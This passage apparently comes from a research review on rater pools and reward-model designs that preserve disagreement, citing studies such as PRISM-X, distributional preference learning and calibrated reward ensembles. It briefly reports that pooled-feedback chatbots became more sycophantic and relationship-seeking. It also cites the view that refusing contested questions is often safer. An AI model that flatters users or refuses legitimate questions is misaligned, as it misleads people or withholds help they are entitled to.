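*The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) presents its results as evidence against the idea that a model comes closer to a group's judgments as the group's share of the raters grows. The researchers asked four small models from the Llama and Qwen families to score social-media posts for hate speech, violence, offensiveness and unacceptability, and compared the scores with those of human raters in four datasets.

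The researchers started with cases in which a model gave a post a score that no human rater had given it. They calculated the distances between the model's probabilities and the human scores, and summarised them in three numbers. They summarised each human rater in a similar way and measured how closely the two summaries matched. For the ten largest groups in one dataset, defined by age, gender and region, they then calculated what share of each group was among the quarter of raters closest to the model. If group membership made no difference, each share would be about 25%.

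Men aged 18 to 30 from Sub-Saharan Africa were the largest group, with 169 raters. When the researchers built the models' summaries from the other three datasets, this group was the furthest from all four models every time, with 21% to 22% of its members in the closest quarter. Women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania, a group of 133, were the closest, at 28% to 29%. Lai and colleagues infer that adding more raters from a group is not enough to align models with that group, and they suspect the cause is the text the models first learned from.

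The inference doesn't follow, because the researchers never trained the models on these ratings, so the size of a group in the dataset could not have affected how the models behave. The study shows which raters some existing models resemble, but not what would happen if a developer added a group's labels to training.

Even the resemblance is uncertain. When the models' summaries came from the same dataset as the raters, the Sub-Saharan men were furthest from only two of the four models. For a third model, 27% of them were in the closest quarter. With one of the other datasets, two models from different companies produced identical figures for all ten groups, so the three-number summary may be too coarse to tell models apart.

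Yang's survey of seven reward models gives better support to the idea that some leanings predate the raters. The models differed in how well they matched people's opinions overall, but they tended to put 60 demographic groups in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. Three of the seven came from the OpenAssistant project, so shared preference data may explain part of the similarity. If the rest comes from the models' earlier training, new raters would have to outweigh that training before they could move the model to their own view. An experiment could measure how many labels that would take.

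### The missing comparison

The argument against broad pools is about how a mixed pool compares with a narrow pool of the same size, on the same answers and with the same amount of training. None of these studies made that comparison. Ali and colleagues compared narrow groups with one another, while Sana and colleagues compared pools that differed in size, topics and repetition as well as in membership.

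A suitable experiment would begin with a fixed set of preference pairs, including many in which the two answers take opposite sides. It would give every pool the same instructions and assign pairs to raters at random, so that the text held no clue to who was rating. With 6,000 pairs and 300 raters, for example, each rater would label 20. The conditions might look like this:

| Condition | Labels | What it would help to isolate |
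|---|---|---|
| Narrow pool | 6,000 from 300 members of one group, repeated for several groups | The quality of a more uniform signal |
| Broad pool | 6,000 from 300 raters across the groups | The effect of mixing at the same size |
| Narrow pool with reversals | The narrow pool's labels, some reversed at random | The effect of contradiction without added value conflict |
| Larger broad pool | 24,000 from 1,200 raters across the groups | Whether more labels make up for any loss |

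The third condition uses the same control as the hedging experiment proposed earlier, and the researchers need to know how much contradiction to add. If two members of the narrow pool agree on 70% of pairs and two members of the broad pool agree on 62%, reversing about 11% of the narrow pool's labels would lower its agreement to match. To measure those rates, the researchers need several raters to judge some of the same pairs. Five repeated questions per rater would be enough to estimate how much of each pool's disagreement is label noise, but too few to assess individual raters.

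Each condition would need several independently recruited pools, because one unusual set of 300 people could decide the result. New raters from every group, including groups outside the narrow pool, would compare the trained models' answers without knowing which model wrote them. To have an 80% chance of detecting a model's advantage when it wins 55% of comparisons, the researchers would need about 800 independent judgments. For a 52% win rate, like the soft panel's against the full pool, they would need about 4,900.

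Researchers should report the results separately for each group and for factual, safety and contested questions. If even people outside the narrow pool preferred its model on factual questions, that would be strong evidence that a consistent signal trains a better model. If outsiders instead preferred the broad pool's model and members of the narrow pool preferred their own, neither signal would be better in general, and choosing between them would mean choosing whom the model should serve.

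Researchers could run parts of this on existing data. With PRISM, they could train models on 20 random panels of 145 raters and on 20 panels that meet the quotas, using the same number of preference pairs for each. With the ratings from Ali and colleagues, they could train on an equal mix of women's and men's ratings, the same size as each single-gender set. They could also compare 1,761 items with one rating each to about 590 items with three, which would show whether it is better to use a fixed number of ratings to cover more answers or to get more opinions on each answer.

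## Training methods that keep the disagreement in the reward

The experiments on the choice of raters all trained a model as if one person had given all the labels. They can't show whether a broad pool causes problems because its members disagree or because the training method can't record their disagreement. If the single score is the main problem, a reward model that can represent disagreement should do better on the same labels. Researchers have tried three such designs.

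| Design | Labels it needs | What it learns | Main extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of scores | One label per pair | An average and a spread for each answer | Almost none |
| Several reward models | Several labels per pair | Reward models with weights that match the raters' votes | Another training run for each model |
| Conditioning | Labels with the rater or context recorded | A score for each answer and each rater or context | Many labels from each person, or written contexts |

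### A spread of scores for each answer

Distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, starts from ordinary preference pairs with no record of the rater. In its mean-and-variance version, the reward model gives each answer an average score μ (mu) and a standard deviation σ (sigma, here a spread and not the logistic function). Together these describe a bell curve of the scores the answer might get as the hidden context varies. The predicted chance that a rater prefers A to B is the chance that a random draw from A's curve is higher than a random draw from B's. Training therefore minimises

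Loss = −log Φ((μ_chosen − μ_rejected) / √(σ_chosen² + σ_rejected²))

where Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below t. Suppose A's average is one point above B's. If both spreads are 0.5, the model predicts that 92% of raters will choose A. If both are 2, it predicts 64%.

An even split between two answers doesn't reveal their spreads, because equal averages predict an even split whatever the spreads are. Estimating the spreads requires comparisons with other answers. Suppose a poor rival has an average of −1, a good rival has an average of 1, and both have a spread of 0.5. An answer with an average of 0 and the same spread beats the poor rival 92% of the time and the good one 8% of the time. With a spread of 4, it would win 60% and 40% of the time. The rival's quality has much less effect on the results when an answer divides people. Careless clicking and different readings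 of the prompt also reduce that effect, so a wide spread doesn't show which of these caused it.

The categorical version replaces the bell curve with probabilities for ten evenly spaced scores. This distribution can have two peaks, so it can represent an argument that half the raters love and half hate.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also define a measure of how much hidden context a dataset contains:

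r² = variance of μ across answers / (variance of μ across answers + average of σ²)

If the answers' average scores have a variance of 3 and the scores for each answer have a variance of 1, r² is 0.75. The remaining quarter of the variation comes from something missing from the reward model's input. r² has been calculated for HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons.

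| Training labels | r², mean-and-variance | r², categorical |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both together | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions detected the mixture without any record of which criterion applied to which label. But a given r² has no fixed meaning, since 0.53 came from mixed criteria under one version and a single criterion under the other. A developer can use r² to compare datasets under the same version, but not to measure how much raters disagree.

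#### The HH-RLHF case study

An ordinary reward model agreed with raters on helpfulness 72.6% of the time when trained on helpfulness labels alone, but 68.2% when trained on helpfulness and safety labels together. It preferred the unsafe answer on 3.7% of adversarial prompts when trained on safety labels alone, and on 25.1% when trained on both sets. The experiment combines different objectives rather than different people's values, so it tests only whether the method can cope with contradictory labels.

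The contradiction was also sharper than in Anthropic's released dataset. The pooled reward model had at first inferred the criterion from the type of prompt, so Siththaranjan and colleagues had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. This probably added label noise too, since GPT-3.5 agreed with the human label only 63% of the time when it judged by the original criterion.

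They then scored answers in two ways, by the mean of the learned distribution and by its 0.01 quantile, the score that an answer should exceed 99% of the time. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, that quantile is μ − 2.33σ. An unsafe answer with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2 has a quantile score of −2.7, so it ranks below a refusal with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, which scores −0.2.

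| Reward model trained on both sets | Score used | Preferred the unsafe answer | Agreed with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance | Average | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance | 0.01 quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical | 0.01 quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

When scored by their averages, both distributional models preferred the unsafe answer more often than the ordinary model did, so learning a distribution gave no protection by itself. The improvement came from scoring by the low quantile instead. With that score, the categorical model preferred the unsafe answer in 25 of the 187 test pairs, compared with 47 for the ordinary model. This recovered a little over half of the caution lost by merging the labels, but none of the lost helpfulness.

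Scoring answers by a low quantile makes sense when the disagreement is between helpfulness and safety. Among people with different values, it gives a veto to whoever likes an answer least. Half of the raters would strongly dislike a firm answer on the Bumiputera privileges, so its 0.01 quantile would be very low and a balanced answer would score higher. The developer would then be deliberately choosing compromise answers, and a few careless raters could get a good answer rejected. In the Pell Grant example the same rule helps, because the worst-served students get 0.50 from the answer that mentions the grant and 0.10 from the one that doesn't. However, the reward model would have to learn those numbers from comparisons, and the proof that comparisons can't always recover average utility applies to this method too.

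### Several reward models that vote

In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues replace the single reward model with a small ensemble. Each reward model has a weight and its own consistent ranking of answers. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for any two answers A and B, the combined weight of the models that rank A higher equals the share of raters who prefer A. Training needs several raters' votes on each pair but no record of who the raters were.

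The measure of error is the squared difference between the two shares. A single deterministic reward model always backs the answer it scores higher, which amounts to predicting that 100% of raters will choose it. If a share p actually choose A, its error on the pair can't be lower than

min(p², (1 − p)²)

This error floor is 0.25 for an even split, 0.16 for 60/40 and 0.01 for 90/10. Two reward models that rank the answers in opposite order, when weighted 0.6 and 0.4 and combined, have no error on the 60/40 pair.

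An ordinary Bradley-Terry model can also achieve zero error by predicting a 60% chance of A. Halpern and colleagues instead use a deterministic comparison that counts only which answer scores higher, because a policy with a weak drift penalty almost always gives that answer, whatever the size of the score gap.

A small ensemble can be enough even for a large pool. Pick k raters at random and suppose that one reward model copies each of them exactly. The share of the k models that prefer A then has an expected squared error of p(1 − p)/k, which is never more than 1/(4k). Eight models therefore bring the average error down to about 0.03, however many raters the pool contains. This shows only that a good ensemble exists. Halpern and colleagues prove that finding a perfectly calibrated one is NP-hard even for a single prompt, which means that no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every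 case. They use an approximate procedure instead:

1. Train one reward model to predict the share of votes that each answer received.
2. Subtract the ensemble's prediction from the actual share. If 60% of raters chose A and the first model backs A, the remainder is 60% − 100%, or −40 points.
3. Train the next reward model on these remainders. A negative remainder pushes it towards B.
4. Adjust all the weights to fit the votes, then repeat from step 2.

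In one experiment, up to eight reward models, each starting from Llama-3-8B, were trained on each of four datasets. Ensembles of two to four had less error on unseen prompts than the lowest error possible for any single deterministic model, and the gains tapered off at about six models.

The floor is easier to beat on some datasets than on others. Two equally weighted models that disagreed about every pair would always predict 50%, and this uninformative prediction beats the floor whenever majorities average less than 75% of the vote. The last column below is based on the assumption that the test pairs are as divided as the whole dataset.

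| Dataset | Labels per pair | Average majority | Error of always predicting 50%, compared with the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 4 | 63% | 0.12 lower |
| HelpSteer2 | 3.5 | 74% | 0.01 lower |
| PersonalLLM | 10, from models | 76% | 0.01 higher |
| Reddit TL;DR | 7.6 | 84% | 0.09 higher |

The result on Reddit TL;DR, a set of comparisons between summaries, is therefore the most convincing, because an ensemble can beat that floor only by predicting where people agree. On MultiPref, constant disagreement among the models would have been enough to beat it. Halpern and colleagues checked that their models actually differed by having each one rank 100 answers to each of 50 new prompts. The rankings diverged, though they diverged least on the Reddit data. These rankings were a stand-in for trained policies, so nobody has yet judged what chatbots trained this way would write.

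The method reproduces the split in raters' votes regardless of its cause. If 20% of raters click the wrong answer to a sum by accident, a well-calibrated ensemble gives a weight of 0.2 to models that score the wrong answer higher. A handful of votes per pair gives only a rough estimate of the true split, and the models in an ensemble may not match real groups of raters, because different mixtures of raters can produce the same vote shares. A developer who wants to use every viewpoint also needs a separate policy for each reward model.

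### A score for each rater or context

#### What the rater's identity adds

A developer who records who gave each label can give the reward model that information as an input. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, split each rater's reward into a shared part and a personal part:

r_u(x, y) = e(x, y) · V(w + d_u)

Here e(x, y) is an existing reward model's representation of prompt x and answer y, a list of 4,096 numbers. V reduces this list to a few learned scales, eight in the main set-up. The shared weights w set how much each scale counts for raters in general, and d_u adjusts them for rater u. Weights can be negative, so the same scale can raise the reward for one rater and lower it for another. Training fits V, w and d_u to each rater's preference pairs under the usual Bradley-Terry assumption, with a penalty on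 large weights. For a new person, the developer keeps V and w fixed and learns only d_u.

Setting every d_u to zero reduces the model to a single score for everyone, which isolates what the rater's identity adds. Eldagla and colleagues ran this test on 200 English-language raters from Community Alignment, with a median of 225 preference pairs each. The existing reward model picked the preferred answer 64% of the time, and the new one 67%. Removing the personal weights changed the new model's accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. For 60 new people, personal weights learned from five pairs each lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, and weights learned from up to 50 pairs were never more accurate than the shared ones.

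The method can find personal differences when they are large. Among 60 simulated raters with strongly opposed tastes, accuracy was 52% with shared weights and 91% with personal weights. Adding an artificial preference to the PRISM data raised accuracy from 54% to 83%, but with PRISM's real labels, personal weights gave no reliable gain.

This result weakens the case against the single score, which reduced accuracy very little on these labels even though the raters came from datasets built to capture disagreement. But there are several possible explanations. Much of the remaining disagreement could be label noise, which knowing the rater would not help predict. Raters' values may also differ in ways that a weighted sum of an older model's features can't express, and restricting Community Alignment to English removed some of its variety. Rare conflicts would also have little effect on average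 accuracy. If personal weights raised accuracy from 50% to 90% on one pair in a hundred, the overall gain would be 0.4 points.

Earlier reports of success warrant caution. Eldagla and colleagues could not match the accuracy published for LoRe, a 2025 method with a similar structure. LoRe's developers told them that a data preparation bug had affected the published figures. On corrected data, LoRe scored about three points lower than the reward model it started from.

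#### A blind test with the original raters

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants from 52 countries, two years after the first study, to talk with four chatbots and judge them without knowing which was which. The researchers had trained one chatbot with DPO on everyone's pooled labels. Another also learned a personal code for each participant, consisting of ten token-sized blocks of numbers placed before the prompt. The other two were an off-the-shelf Llama model and a model that received a written description of the participant.

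Participants preferred both chatbots trained on PRISM labels to the other two. The personal code brought only marginal gains over pooled training. Pooling a broad group's labels was therefore enough to beat a generic model, though the study included no narrow pool for comparison.

The pooled model may not have treated everyone alike. Kirk and colleagues point out that different people tend to ask different things, so a model trained on pooled feedback can learn which answers suit which kinds of prompt. This is close to tailoring answers to the rater unintentionally, and it would narrow the gap between the two chatbots. Some participants' tastes may also have changed in two years. Both trained models became wordier, more sycophantic and more inclined to seek a relationship with the user, and conditioning on the rater can't correct such tendencies when most raters favor them.

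#### The price in labels

Learning an individual's preferences requires many labels from that person. *PRISM* averages about 19.5 comparisons per person, according to *EXACT* (2026), and has only about ten for some people. *One Adapts to Any* (2026), which tests another personalised reward model, uses 100 or 150 pairs from each known rater of Reddit summaries and 50 from each new one. *PEARL* (2026) notes that neither Chatbot Arena nor Anthropic's dataset identifies raters, so some of the best-known data can't be used for this.

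When the total number of labels is fixed, a developer who collects enough from each rater to model them individually may end up with a narrow pool of raters. For example, 6,000 labels could come from 300 raters at 20 labels each, but from only about 27 raters at 225 each, which was typical in the Community Alignment sample.

#### Stating the context in words

Instead of asking who the rater is, a developer can record what she had in mind. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, divide the judgment into two steps: choose a context, such as a criterion or a description of the user, then score the answers within it. They show that the error in the score gap is at most

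error given the right context + change in the predicted gap from choosing the wrong context

Suppose a technical answer should score 2 points higher than a plain one when the reader is a doctor. The reward model scores it 1.5 points higher for a doctor and 1 point lower for a patient, but misidentifies the doctor as a patient. The limit on its error is 3 points, with 0.5 from the inaccurate score for doctors and 2.5 from misidentifying the reader.

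To train reward models for the second step, Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo create more than 20,000 examples in which a change of context reverses the preferred answer, so a model that ignores the context can only guess. After training on these, a model with 7 billion parameters used context better than GPT-4 Turbo and the larger Llama 3 70B on the datasets tested. They also found that 16 to 32 of a user's preferences were enough to infer a useful profile. This is more encouraging than the results for Community Alignment, but Pitis and colleagues designed their examples to make the right choice easy once the context was known, and real people may be harder to summarise.

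Stating the context works best when raters disagree because the instructions were unclear. Once they record what they took "helpful" to mean, their ratings no longer contradict one another. But two raters can agree completely on the context of the Bumiputera question and still want different answers.

Demographic profiles are easier to collect than personal labels, but they leave out disagreement within groups. In *DVMap*, Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict answers to the World Values Survey from 11 facts about a person, including religion, income and occupation. They discarded about 9% of the samples because people with identical profiles had given different answers. Only about a third of the samples shared a profile with another, so they could not check the rest for disagreement. Even after this filtering, the model correctly predicted just 48.6% of the answers for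 new profiles.

### Who sets the default

None of the three designs settles how a chatbot should respond to an unknown user. With a spread of scores, the developer still has to choose the average, a low quantile or some other summary. With an ensemble, she has to decide how to use the models. Conditioning needs a fallback for unknown users, and in both studies of individual raters the fallback came from pooled labels. Kirk and colleagues give these users a generic code learned from all the participants. Eldagla and colleagues use the shared weights, where raters who labelled more pairs have more influence.

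Suppose people split 60 to 40 in favour of the privileges on the Malaysian question. As in the earlier yes-or-no example, an answer is worth 1 to people on its side and 0 to people on the other side. Here a balanced answer is also possible, and it is worth 0.5 to everyone. What the chatbot should say then depends on the rule.

| Rule for an unknown user | Answer |
|---|---|
| Highest average value | Keep the privileges, with an average of 0.6 |
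| Highest value for the worse-off side | Balanced, with 0.5 for everyone |
| Sample in proportion to opinion | Keep the privileges 60% of the time, equal treatment 40% |
| Present the range of views | Both arguments in one reply |

All four can use the same knowledge of people's preferences. Halpern and colleagues suggest the last two as uses for an ensemble, along with letting users choose a viewpoint. They add that on highly contested questions, a neutral answer or even a refusal is often safer than mirroring the population. Pitis and colleagues note that once contexts are explicit, a developer can combine them by Borda count, average utility or the votes of a chosen jury.

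Developers also have to decide how much each group counts. *Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares weighting groups by population, weighting them equally and giving smaller groups more weight, though it estimates survey opinions and does not train a reward model. Equal weights matched real surveys slightly better overall, partly because the method's predictions were worse for the larger groups. That is a good reason for equal weights in a forecast from this method, but it doesn't show that a small group deserves as much say as a large one. In the Malaysian example, weighting the two camps equally would turn a 60/40 majority into a tie.

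As the objection says, these methods don't choose a rule for combining the raters' preferences, but they make the choice visible and adjustable. A pooled reward model applies the Borda count whether or not anyone chose it, and the answer it ranks first can depend on which weak answers happened to be in the data. A developer who has kept the disagreement can compare several rules on the same labels before training a policy, and can change the rule later without hiring the raters again, but users will know which rule she chose only if she publishes it.
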